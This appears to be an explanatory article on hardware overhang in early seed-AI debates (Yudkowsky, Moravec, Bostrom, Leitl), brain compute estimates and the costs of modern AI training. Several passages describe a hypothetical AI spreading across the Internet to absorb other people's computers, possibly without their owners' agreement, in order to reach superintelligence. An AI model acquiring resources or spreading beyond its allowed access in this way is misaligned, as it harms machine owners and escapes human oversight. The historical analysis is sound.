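# Hardware overhang and the takeover of networked computers in early seed AI scenarios

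## What was a seed AI, and who expected one to take off?

A seed AI is a hypothetical computer program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself, and so improve its ability to redesign itself. Around 2000, a small group of writers on two Internet mailing lists, Extropians and SL4, argued over whether such a program could go from below human intelligence to far above it in weeks, days or even hours. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American writer who introduced the term in 1998, thought it probably would. The argument was partly about software and partly about hardware, including how much computing power a mind needs and how quickly a program could get more.

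The idea of a machine that builds better machines dates back at least to the 1960s, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities would design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the event its usual name, the singularity, at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. He described it as a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Based on the trend in computer hardware, Vinge (1993) wrote in *Technological Singularity* that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He also thought that the software would probably need many false starts, in which case self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful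 than the brain.

Good's machine is already much smarter than people when the intelligence explosion starts, but Yudkowsky's does not have to be, so in principle it can begin on less computing power than a full human-level mind would need.

### The lists and the people on them

The Extropians list belonged to the Extropy Institute, an organisation of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. In April 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) described the list's usual content in *LIST: Singularitarians* as spectacular technology, futuristic science, anarcho-capitalist ethics and heated debates about policy in the remote future. He also passed on complaints that members discussed too little that was practical, that none of them had the resources to do anything, and that there were too many poor posts. His remedy was a restricted list for people with "time, brains, influence,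 or money" to contribute.

The new list took its name from the word "Singularitarian", which had first meant anyone who believed that a singularity would come. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) redefined it as someone who thinks the creation of greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to bring it about. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set 2010 as the target for a seed AI, with 2005 preferable. Yudkowsky meant these dates as deadlines rather than forecasts. He feared that nanotechnology, manufacturing at the scale of molecules, would give someone a weapon able to destroy humanity, and he wanted AI to come first.

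SL4 opened soon afterwards, and Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its first message to 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale Yudkowsky had devised for how startling people find ideas about the future. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, an invitation to an online chat, Yudkowsky explained that the list was meant more for advanced topics than for "rehashing the basics". On 27 July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins. Its stated purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant that the AI would benefit people and not harm them. The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2013.

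Besides Yudkowsky, who was nineteen at the beginning of 1999, a few people recur in the arguments about hardware. Eugene Leitl was a chemist and James Rogers a software engineer. Hal Finney, a programmer who had worked on the encryption program PGP, took part in a long Extropians debate about Vinge's ideas in September 1998, preserved in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998). Robert Bradbury was known for the "Matrioshka brain", a design for a computer made of nested shells around a star. Ben Goertzel had the most direct experience of trying to build a general AI, as chief technology officer of a company called Webmind. Webmind closed on 2 April 2001, and Goertzel wrote about the bankruptcy a week later in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001). He became the Singularity Institute's director of research in 2007.

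Much of the surviving argument about hardware is on the Extropians list rather than SL4, although many of the same people wrote on both. A page about the SL4 chat room mentioned "considerable overlap" between its visitors and those of the Extropy room. Traffic between the lists was ordinary. In April 2001, for example, Arctic Fox (2001), in *Re: [isml] Making HAL Your Pal* sent Extropians readers to the SL4 archive for recent discussions of an open-source seed AI. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* makes some 256,000 messages from the Extropians archive searchable.

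### Seed AI and hard takeoff in the words of the time

The closest thing to a working seed AI was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Eurisko consisted almost entirely of heuristics, which were rules of thumb written as short pieces of code. Some heuristics spliced and mutated others, including the ones that did the mutating. Many of the results crashed, but Eurisko discarded them and kept running. It changed its own code without understanding what the code was for. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, called it "in a sense" the first attempt at a seed AI, but one without general intelligence.

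A true seed AI would acquire that understanding as it improved. *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes three stages. In the first, programmers build towards general intelligence while the system modifies itself blindly, much as Eurisko did. In the second, the system uses its general intelligence to understand its own design, and rewrites itself from the programmers' language into machine code of its own making. In the third, its skills, especially in design, rise to human level. More hardware could produce some or all of these last gains. Yudkowsky's wording is "and/or acquisition of additional hardware computing power, until Singularity is reached".

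"Takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Yudkowsky defined a "hard" takeoff at least three ways in 2001 alone:

- In June, in the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI*, it was a transition from human-equivalent intelligence or below to superintelligence in "days or hours". A table in the same work allowed "weeks or hours", against "months or years" for a slow takeoff.
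- In August, in *Milestones for GISAI*, the definition had no clock in it. A hard takeoff had begun once the AI was on a curve of self-improvement that needed little further human input and would not stop until it was well past human intelligence.
- In December, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: TRANSHUMANIST DEFINITIONS*, wrote of "hours or weeks rather than months or decades".

The versions of a hard takeoff that give a timescale all fall between minutes and months, which leaves years or decades for a slow one. The August version instead depends on whether the AI needs help, and an AI that needed none could still take ten years.

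Not everyone on Extropians expected a seed AI to improve so quickly. In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson argued from the long record of human improvement that people try the easy, large improvements first, so later ones are harder to find. He added that the whole world economy improves together, rather than any single creature improving alone, and that most growth comes from many small gains. He asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long stream of easy, large improvements when nothing else had.

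Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, replied that these were poor analogies, because evolution improves humans from outside while a seed AI would improve itself. He argued that each gain in intelligence either brings enough extra efficiency to sustain the next gain or does not, so he expected "sharp snaps and bottlenecks", with slow progress only where people intervened or added computing power. He saw a similar pattern in the history of AI, with a few big successes among a great many failures. He said he was not certain and was guessing where the first bottleneck would come.

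Yudkowsky's either-or argument settles less than he wanted because it bears on whether improvement continues, but not on how long each round takes. The length of a round depends partly on the computer the AI runs on, and Yudkowsky granted that a slow enough AI might go through its "snap" in slow motion.

### The 1999 ladder of minds

The connection between intelligence and hardware is clearest in a message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians mailing list on 19 February 1999. Another member, Jeff Davis, had asked whether anyone could build a self-enhancing AI with the hardware of the day. In his reply, *Re: Is an SI possible with todays hardware?*, Yudkowsky (1999) gave dates for when various machines might run a seed AI, followed by a ranked list of minds.

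| Level | Ability or processing power | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|
| Seed AI | "A lot dumber than human", but able to enhance itself | A supercomputer or a large cluster of PCs, according to the same message |
| Mortal | Human | A human brain |
| Transhuman | Two or four times human power, or substantially smarter without a great gain in speed | A supercomputer or an enhanced human |
| Superintelligence | 100 or 1,000 times human power, at thousands or millions of times human speed | A planetary network |
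| Power | The full potential computing power of a planet's or a sun's mass | Shells of molecular-scale or smaller processors around a star |
| Omega Point | Infinite | Possibly new universes, created for the purpose |

Above all of these he put the Singularity itself, with the comment "It ain't tellin'."

The upper levels are partly a joke, and none of the numbers comes with a calculation. Read literally, the entry for superintelligence describes a mind with a thousand times the brain's processing power that runs a million times faster than a person. That leaves it only a thousandth of the brain's operations for each moment of its own experience, so either its software is far more efficient than the brain's or the figures are imprecise. In the lower levels, a transhuman mind fits on one supercomputer while a superintelligence needs the planet's network, so an AI would have to spread to outside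 computers to get from one level to the other.

### Two assumptions about hardware

Computers in 2000 were weak by present standards but improving fast. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years for decades, a trend known as Moore's law, and a new desktop PC could do roughly a billion elementary operations per second. Researchers who wanted more computing power on a small budget built Beowulf clusters, parallel computers made from ordinary PCs and a fast local network. Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker had built the first at NASA in 1994. Yudkowsky remarked in *The Plan to Singularity* that supercomputers also increasingly consisted of thousands of Pentium processors, so their cost depended on the price of desktop chips.

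Other projects pooled PCs that were far apart. The University of California, Berkeley, launched SETI@home in May 1999. It sent pieces of radio-telescope recordings to volunteers' home computers, which searched the recordings for signals from other civilisations while their owners were not using them. It soon had millions of participants. A million PCs at a billion operations per second each come to 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, on the order of a hundred times the speed of the fastest supercomputer of the time. SETI@home could use such scattered computers because none of them had to wait for results from another, but few programs can be divided this way.

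The expectation of a hard takeoff drew on this hardware in two ways. First, it assumed that the world already had, or would soon have, enough computing power for a seed AI to grow on. Later writers called this a hardware overhang, meaning that far more computing power is available than a newly invented AI needs. Existing computers would have to support the AI's growth only until it could invent new hardware. Yudkowsky bet that, with control of all the hardware on the planet and enough time to write the software, he could run something able to enhance itself to that point "before it ran out of room".

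The second assumption was that the AI could multiply its computing power by spreading to other machines on the Internet. On the 1999 ladder, the superintelligence has between 25 and 500 times the processing power of the transhuman. If Moore's law doubled processing power every eighteen months to two years, an AI that stayed on one machine would wait about seven to eighteen years for that increase. Buying more computers would be quicker, but someone would have to pay for them, install them and supply the electricity. If the computers were already running and connected, the AI would need only to reach them and put them to use, which might take days.

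Yudkowsky also counted on better software to shorten the wait. In December 2001 he explained that most hard-takeoff scenarios involved AI because an AI would probably be able "to rapidly absorb enormous amounts of computing power" and could rewrite its own source code. He added that its basic elements would run at two billion cycles per second, against about 200 for a neuron. Of these advantages, only absorbing computing power depends on having spare hardware within reach.

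The word "absorb" doesn't specify whether the owners of the computers would have agreed. Yudkowsky had at first planned to run the final stage of the project across the Internet himself. He abandoned this plan in *The Plan to Singularity*, largely because such a public project would tempt governments to regulate it, but he still thought an AI might end up on the network. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he advised designers to plan for an AI running on "Internet-distributed untrusted hardware", although he expected the first one to be developed on a conventional multiprocessor machine.

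## How much computing power did they think a seed AI would need?

No seed AI existed to measure, so people usually based estimates of its hardware needs on the human brain. They estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to match the brain, then extended the trend in computer speeds to see when computers would be that fast. This method gives a figure for a human-level mind. A seed AI might need less, or it might need more if its programmers were less efficient than evolution. Yudkowsky's suggestions between 1998 and 2000 ranged from computers that a small institute could keep in its basement to a supercomputer that nobody had built yet.

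### Estimates from the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known estimate, and he changed it twice. As Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), the orthodox view in the early 1970s was that AI researchers already had enough computing power. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of the field, wrote that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Computers then did about a million operations per second. Moravec was trying to get one to see in three dimensions, and it was far too slow to do even that in real time.

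In 1974 Moravec wrote up a first estimate of 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second for the whole brain by comparing switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits. This was a million times the computing power researchers had, and they thought the estimate horribly pessimistic. Moravec figured that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach it in about ten years by connecting a million of Intel's new single-chip computers, for a few billion dollars.

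By the mid-1980s he had switched to the retina, because biologists understood what it did and robot vision programs did something similar. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave the calculation in this form:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10<sup>6</sup> × 10 × 100 = 10<sup>9</sup> operations per second.
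3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>5</sup> = 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second.

Most of the uncertainty is in the last step. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume, and got 10<sup>13</sup>. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. In the 1998 paper, he estimated that the retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. With those counts, the old method would give 10<sup>12</sup>.

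Moravec checked his result against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He rated its chess chips as equivalent to 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one thirtieth efficient at chess. The check is weak because he had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency.

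His figure allows each neuron 1,000 operations per second, which he said was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He assumed very efficient programs that would reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) estimated the computing power needed to simulate every neuron individually. He multiplied 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second along each synapse and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>, which he gave as 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. He thought the true requirement could not be much higher but might be much lower, since large pools of neurons often have to fire together to make a signal stand out from the noise. For the lower end, he used Moravec's figure of 10<sup>14</sup>.

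The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 did 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second. Bostrom expected the best machines to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024, depending on whether speeds doubled every 12 or 18 months. AI researchers might have to wait up to another ten years for access to machines that fast.

He also noticed a problem with the lower figure. Someone has to know what a thousand neurons do before replacing them with a program that needs less computing power. If the only way to find out is to build a whole working brain first, the first human-level AI would need computing power closer to the upper figure.

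The inventor Ray Kurzweil's estimate fell between the two. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, or 200 for each of the hundred trillion connections he counted between neurons. He expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing in about twenty years. His trend was steeper than the usual version of Moore's law. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, wrote that computer speed per dollar had doubled every three years before 1950 and was now doubling every year. The appendix to his later book, *SingularityisNear Appendix*, lowers the estimate for the brain to 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second and predicts that a thousand dollars will buy that much computing around 2023.

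Estimates from around 2000 ranged from 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. That factor of a thousand is ten doublings, or ten to fifteen years at the rates Bostrom used. Later work did not narrow the range. *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, by the research group AI Impacts, put the cost of matching a brain between $3 an hour and $1 trillion an hour.

Moravec and Bostrom also disagreed about which computers counted. Moravec estimated that the biggest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power, and that their successors ten years later would be more than powerful enough. But he didn't expect anyone to "tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset" to make one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. He therefore expected human-like machines in the 2020s, when he thought a fast enough computer would cost about $1,000. This reasoning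 applies to a machine that is only as useful as a person. Someone who expected the machine to improve itself into a superintelligence would have had good reason to pay for the supercomputer.

### Yudkowsky's estimates in 1998 and 1999

Yudkowsky rarely gave his own estimates in operations per second and more often named a machine or a date. In *Singularity Analysis*, a reply to the philosopher Max More and other critics of Vinge, Yudkowsky (1998) argued that self-improvement would almost certainly need some minimum of computing power before it could sustain itself. He wrote that a sufficiently advanced superintelligence might manage to write a suitable program for a Mac Plus, but that it was "improbable that any human or seed AI could do so". Moravec rated the Mac Plus, a home computer from 1986, at half a million operations per second, about half of what McCarthy had considered enough for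 human-level AI.

In the same essay, Yudkowsky wrote that the computing power a seed AI would need depended on how good human programmers were compared with the brain's "neural programmer", the process, specified by the genes, that wires up a growing brain. If people could write more efficient programs than that process does, a seed AI might reach human-equivalent ability on a tenth of the brain's power. If they were much worse at it, even a crude and almost unconscious version could need a hundred times the brain's power. On Moravec's figure for the brain, the range is 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. Yudkowsky thought that in the favourable case the program might run on the Internet of 1998, or on a single supercomputer twenty years later.

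Yudkowsky's message of 19 February 1999, which includes the ladder of minds, has similar dates. He expected a single supercomputer to be able to run a seed AI in 2020 at the earliest, and a Beowulf cluster in 2010. He also considered a "super-Beowulf", software that would let the whole Internet work as one parallel computer. He did not believe the claims he had heard that such software existed, but he expected it to take far less programming than the AI itself. He wrote that with a super-Beowulf and a "substantial" part of the Internet, "we could do it right now, if we had the software".

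These dates imply a lot of hardware. If supercomputers had kept doubling at the rates Bostrom used, the fastest one in 2020 would do between 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. Even the lower figure is close to Bostrom's upper figure for a complete human brain, and Yudkowsky was talking about a program "a lot dumber than human". Either he expected supercomputers to improve more slowly than Bostrom did, or he thought a seed AI would be very inefficient. He didn't say which, or explain why a cluster of PCs would be ready ten years before a supercomputer.

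In December 1999 IBM announced Blue Gene, a supercomputer for studying how proteins fold. According to Bostrom, IBM planned for it to do more than 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second by about 2005. Yudkowsky wrote on Extropians that any "half-decent" seed AI should be able to adapt its software to Blue Gene's unusual hardware, and that this would not take human intelligence or much raw power. He was more worried that the programmers might need a computer like Blue Gene to get the AI as far as rewriting its own machine code or, worse, just to develop the design.

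Developing an AI can take much more hardware than running the finished program. Moravec expected something similar for robots. He wrote that factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's computer, would process large training sets and distil the results into programs, which the manufacturer could copy into any number of robots. None of the brain estimates includes the hardware for development, since they are all for a mind that already works.

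### The hardware plan and its budget

*The Plan to Singularity* deals with the hardware problem near the end, after a long series of simpler AI products. The seed AI, which Yudkowsky named Elisson, would by then be running on the project's own computers. One version would rewrite itself with much more creativity than before and show "flashes of smartness", but would clearly be running into the limits of the machines it was on. Yudkowsky saw three possibilities at that point:

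- The computers in the Singularity Institute's basement are good enough, and hardware is not a problem.
- The Institute can rent adequate hardware for "a few days and a couple of million bucks", and does so quietly.
- No adequate hardware exists. The Institute tries the best computer available, fails, and goes on with its research until a significantly better one comes out.

By then Yudkowsky planned to rent a supercomputer instead of using the Internet. Two million dollars was a reasonable price for the time. Bostrom mentions an $85 million computer that IBM was to install at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in 2000. If the owner wrote it off over four years, it would cost about $58,000 a day before staff and electricity, so two million dollars would cover about a month. However, Livermore is a nuclear weapons laboratory and might not have rented it out. The computer was designed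 for 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, a tenth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Even if the Institute had rented it, a seed AI would have had enough power only in the most favourable of the cases he described in 1998.

The third possibility made him worry about the computer industry. Chip factories were getting more expensive, and he thought PC owners were starting to wonder whether they needed the fastest new machine. If they stopped buying, nobody would pay for the chips that went into supercomputers. He therefore wanted Singularitarians to encourage "ultracomputing", software that would do something very useful with enormous amounts of computing power. He also hoped that better programming tools would let chip makers put a thousand simple processors on a chip, which would lead to supercomputers with a billion processors. "With any luck at all", he wrote, that would be more than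 enough for a seed AI. His plan did not depend on these chips, because new chips take years to develop.

The budget at the end of the plan is tiny compared with all this. Yudkowsky guessed that the Institute would need about $100,000 to get started and $300,000 in hand to be sure of surviving for three years. But this money was for two programmers, one working on a new programming language called Flare and the other, Yudkowsky himself, on Aicore One, an early AI system much simpler than a seed AI. Even with around $10 million, he was not sure that supercomputer time would be easy to get. He thought the Institute would "definitely" be able to reach the singularity with somewhere between $100 million and $1 billion, and with that much it might have its own supercomputer.

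After the Institute was founded in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note to the plan saying that much of it was obsolete. He wrote that he now understood seed AI better and that it might take "fewer resources than previously thought". A private team would build it in three stages. The note doesn't mention processors or operations per second. The earlier plan had called for thousands of volunteers and an entire AI industry, so the resources he hoped to save may have been mostly people and money. He kept the old plan as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than he expected.

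### Leitl's threshold

In October 2000, people on Extropians argued about whether anyone could prevent the creation of a dangerous AI. Brian Atkins, one of the Institute's founders, thought that hackers and scientists would be producing AIs within twenty years at most, and that no police force would be there to contain them. Finney (2000) replied in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas* that superhuman AI could easily take longer. Finney argued that computer speeds might level off, as other technologies had, that software had never improved very fast, and that AI researchers had a record of being too optimistic.

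Eugene Leitl joined in the next day, writing that intelligence was "not only a software problem" and that hardware and software were both bottlenecks. He judged hardware by how many bits it could store and how fast it could change them. Below a certain threshold, he argued, even provably optimal software would not get beyond the human scale. He didn't put a number on the threshold, but he considered the Internet as a whole "certainly adequate". So although individual computers might be too small, he wanted people to secure the networks against worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another.

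Leitl saw no way to produce robust, adaptive and complex systems except with evolutionary algorithms. These programs generate many variants of a design, test them, and breed from the best. He called the method "dirt stupid", but evolution had produced people. It also uses a great deal of computing power, because each variant has to be run to find out how well it works. Leitl's expectations about hardware fit this approach. He expected the first molecular circuits within twenty years, and asked how much hardware the average hacker would have by 2020.

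Leitl and Yudkowsky agreed that the Internet contained enough computing power for a seed AI. They differed more on how far good design could reduce the amount needed. Yudkowsky thought the right program might run on a few computers in a basement, while Leitl relied on a method that uses computing power to make up for poor design.

The table lists the estimates by date. Those from Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil are for a human-level mind, and most of the others are for a seed AI.

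| Author | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| McCarthy, as recalled by Moravec | Early 1970s | Existing computers, about 10<sup>6</sup> operations per second |
| Moravec | 1974 | 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second, from switching in the brain |
| Moravec | 1988 | 10<sup>13</sup>, from the retina and the number of neurons |
| Moravec | 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup>, from the retina and the volume of the brain |
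| Bostrom | 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Yudkowsky | 1998 | More than a Mac Plus; possibly a tenth of the brain's power, possibly a hundred times as much |
| Yudkowsky | February 1999 | A large part of the Internet at once, a Beowulf cluster in 2010, or one supercomputer in 2020 at the earliest |
| Yudkowsky | December 1999 | No figure; development might need a computer like Blue Gene, planned for 10<sup>15</sup> |
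| Yudkowsky | 2000 | The Institute's own computers, a supercomputer rented for about $2 million, or a better one than any available |
| Yudkowsky | After July 2000 | Possibly "fewer resources" than in the earlier plan |
| Leitl | October 2000 | An unstated threshold, which the Internet as a whole exceeds |
| Kurzweil, in Edge | Early 2000s | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second |

### Why software seemed the harder problem

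Yudkowsky accepted that a seed AI would need some minimum of hardware, but he expected to spend most of his effort on software. He wrote in *The Plan to Singularity* that a seed AI would take "a tremendous amount of original, brilliant coding and architectural design". He did not believe that a few simple principles would be enough, even when combined with a lot of hardware or a lot of knowledge. He thought AI researchers had got into the habit of looking for simple principles because the field's founders had weak computers, planned projects small enough for them, and so adopted theories of the mind that promised success on that scale. He considered Eurisko the only attempt at a whole mind. From Lenat's papers on it, he concluded that the main talent needed was the ability to "grit your teeth" and write all the features the program required.

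Bostrom, by contrast, thought that AI could not have succeeded in the 1970s, whatever theories researchers had, because computers then had about the processing power of an insect and achieved roughly an insect's intelligence.

Yudkowsky also argued that a well-designed mind could need less computing power than a brain. Evolution produced the brain without foresight, by keeping whatever happened to work. The article *computing overhang*, on the forum LessWrong, later summarised his argument that planning and forward thinking are recent additions to the brain, that the brain is poorly adapted to deliberation, and that a designer could reach general intelligence by a completely different route. A seed AI could also rewrite its own code, and would need less hardware if it found a way to do the same work in fewer steps.

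Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to be good at working with code. People have a visual cortex that makes shapes easy to grasp, but nothing similar for code, and he compared a human programmer to a blind person painting a picture pixel by pixel. He wanted to give the AI a "codic cortex", a part specialised in code.

Dan Fabulich (2000), in *Re: SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, quoted Yudkowsky's description of how an AI would improve itself. Intelligence has many parts with different tasks, just as the brain has more than a hundred distinct areas. The AI could take one part at a time, treat it as a separate process with a clear task, and make it faster or more accurate, so it would not have to solve the vague problem of making itself more intelligent. These improvements would add up.

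Finney doubted that a coding cortex could do more than parse a program and make local improvements to it, which existing tools already did. To go further, it would have to understand what the code was for, and he did not see how an unintelligent fragment of a mind could do that. Fabulich answered that the fragment would have the rest of the mind to work with, and that programmers would supply much of the necessary knowledge by hand. But he admitted that most of the difficulty remained. He sometimes wondered whether Yudkowsky's idea was just that "once we hand code an AI, transhuman AI will be the easy part", and added that one could strongly doubt even this.

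Self-improvement also does little to reduce the hardware needed at the start. An AI cannot optimise its own code until it is running and can understand it, so the first version can only be as efficient as its human programmers made it. Yudkowsky's worry about Blue Gene and Bostrom's point about having to build a whole brain before anyone could simplify it were both versions of this problem.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky considered whether enough hardware could make up for poor software, as an emergency measure in case nanotechnology arrived before AI. Programmers would design a "brute-force" seed AI before any computer could run it, then wait for computers built from molecular parts. The AI would compensate for its lack of intelligence by searching through far more possibilities, as Deep Blue had done against Kasparov. He did not know whether brute force could reach human intelligence,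 but judged from evolutionary history that it was "worth a shot". So he considered software the harder problem on the computers he expected to have, but was less sure about much more powerful ones.

The first real test of the brain estimates came in 2005. In a postscript that October, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, more than Moravec's figure for the brain, and that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. One would expect this if software was the constraint, but also if Bostrom's upper figure was right, because Blue Gene/L was still almost 400 times too slow for that. AI researchers also had little chance to use such machines. Moravec had remarked the year before that existing supercomputers were not available for work on robots.

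## How much hardware does deep learning need, and who can pay for it?

All the estimates from around 2000 were for the hardware needed to run a mind. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, has an earlier and far more expensive stage called training, which produces the mind. A developer sets up a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and computers adjust the parameters until the network does something useful. Running the finished network to get answers or actions from it is called inference.

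The seed AI scenarios had little like training, because Yudkowsky expected programmers to write the first version by hand and the program to rewrite itself from there. The nearest equivalents were Moravec's factory supercomputers and Leitl's evolutionary algorithms, which would have used most of their computing power before an intelligent program existed.

### Counting the operations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The computer compares this prediction with the real next token, works out how a small change in each parameter would have improved it, and adjusts all the parameters slightly. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks and the computer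 adjusts it to make whatever worked more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

A simple rule gives the approximate cost of pretraining:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

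Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes 2 of these, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the adjustments takes about 4 more, because the computer has to trace the error back through both the parameters and the network's intermediate results. Inference takes only the 2 operations for the prediction. For models that use only part of the network for each token, only the parameters in use count.

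Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

1. Training takes 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.
2. A chip that does 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second would need 1.8 × 10<sup>10</sup> seconds.
3. Divided by 3,600, that is 5 million chip-hours.

The speed in step 2 is about half the peak of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, at the precision common in training. Chips rarely reach their peak because they sit idle until data arrives or other chips finish their work. At the step 2 speed, one chip would take 570 years to train the model, and 10,000 would take three weeks.

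No computer of 2000 could have trained the model. Livermore's $85 million machine, at 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, would have needed more than 28,000 years, and Blue Gene, at its planned 10<sup>15</sup>, would have needed 285. A computer with the speed Moravec gave for the brain, 10<sup>14</sup>, would take about 2,850 years, but in principle it could then use the trained model to write 500 tokens a second, faster than anyone reads. So even a correct estimate of the hardware needed to run a mind can be of little help in predicting when somebody could make one.

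### What a training run costs

Most developers rent their chips, often at confidential prices, but published figures allow a rough estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew during that year from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s to about 1.7 million. If it grew at a steady rate, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 900,000 H100s on average and paid about $2 per hour for each.

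At $2 an hour, the 100-billion-parameter model costs $10 million to train. A more recent deal suggests an upper limit. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data centre equivalent to about 300,000 H100s and part of a second one. Even if the whole payment were for the first, the price would be $5.70 an hour, and the training run would cost $29 million. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium.

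Electricity is a small part of the cost. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips. Five million chip-hours would therefore use up to about 7 gigawatt-hours, about as much as 600 American homes use in a year.

The $10 million covers one successful pretraining run. It excludes later reinforcement learning, failed runs, staff, data, and the experiments used to choose a design. Experiments may be the largest expense. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and development computing power for experiments and other research rather than final training runs, and finds the same pattern at other companies.

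A company that copies methods others have worked out should need fewer experiments. Epoch AI tested this on MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their research spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax used a larger share of its research computing for final training runs, as expected of a company catching up, but Z.ai did not. The comparison covers only three companies, so it is weak evidence either way.

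Yudkowsky had planned to rent a supercomputer for a couple of million dollars. At 2025 prices, that would buy about a million chip-hours, or about a fifth of the run in the example. His guess that the Singularity Institute could "definitely" succeed with $100 million to $1 billion looks more realistic as a budget for one of the largest training runs, though it would not cover the research leading up to that run.

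### Why developers keep paying for larger runs

Developers can predict much of what a larger run will bring. They measure a model by its loss, a number that falls as the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. In 2020 Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who both later helped to found Anthropic, published experiments with colleagues at OpenAI in which loss fell smoothly as they increased the parameters, the training text and the computing power. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's DeepMind fitted this one in 2022:

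loss = 1.69 + 406 / parameters<sup>0.34</sup> + 411 / tokens<sup>0.28</sup>

The 1.69 is the loss from unpredictability in the text itself, which no model can remove. The other terms are the avoidable loss from having too small a network and too little text. For the model with 100 billion parameters, they are 0.07 and 0.08, for a total loss of about 1.85. If the developer uses ten times as much computing power and divides the increase evenly between parameters and tokens, the loss falls to 1.80, which removes about 30% of the avoidable loss. Another tenfold increase would remove about 30% of what is left. These figures apply to one dataset and one type of network, but Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

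The same formula shows how to divide a fixed training budget between parameters and text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model reaches the lowest loss for a given amount of computation with about 20 training tokens per parameter. The model in the example has 150 tokens per parameter. For 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, their ratio gives a network of about 270 billion parameters trained on 5.5 trillion tokens. Many developers choose a smaller network and more text because a smaller network is cheaper to run. To write each token, the example model needs little more than a third of the operations that the larger network would, so a company with hundreds of millions of users soon makes up for the less efficient training.

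Scaling laws fit Yudkowsky's picture of self-improvement poorly. He expected "sharp snaps and bottlenecks", whereas loss falls gradually and each further reduction takes more compute than the last. But loss measures only how well a model predicts, and its skill at a particular task can improve much more suddenly.

### The largest runs and the largest data centres

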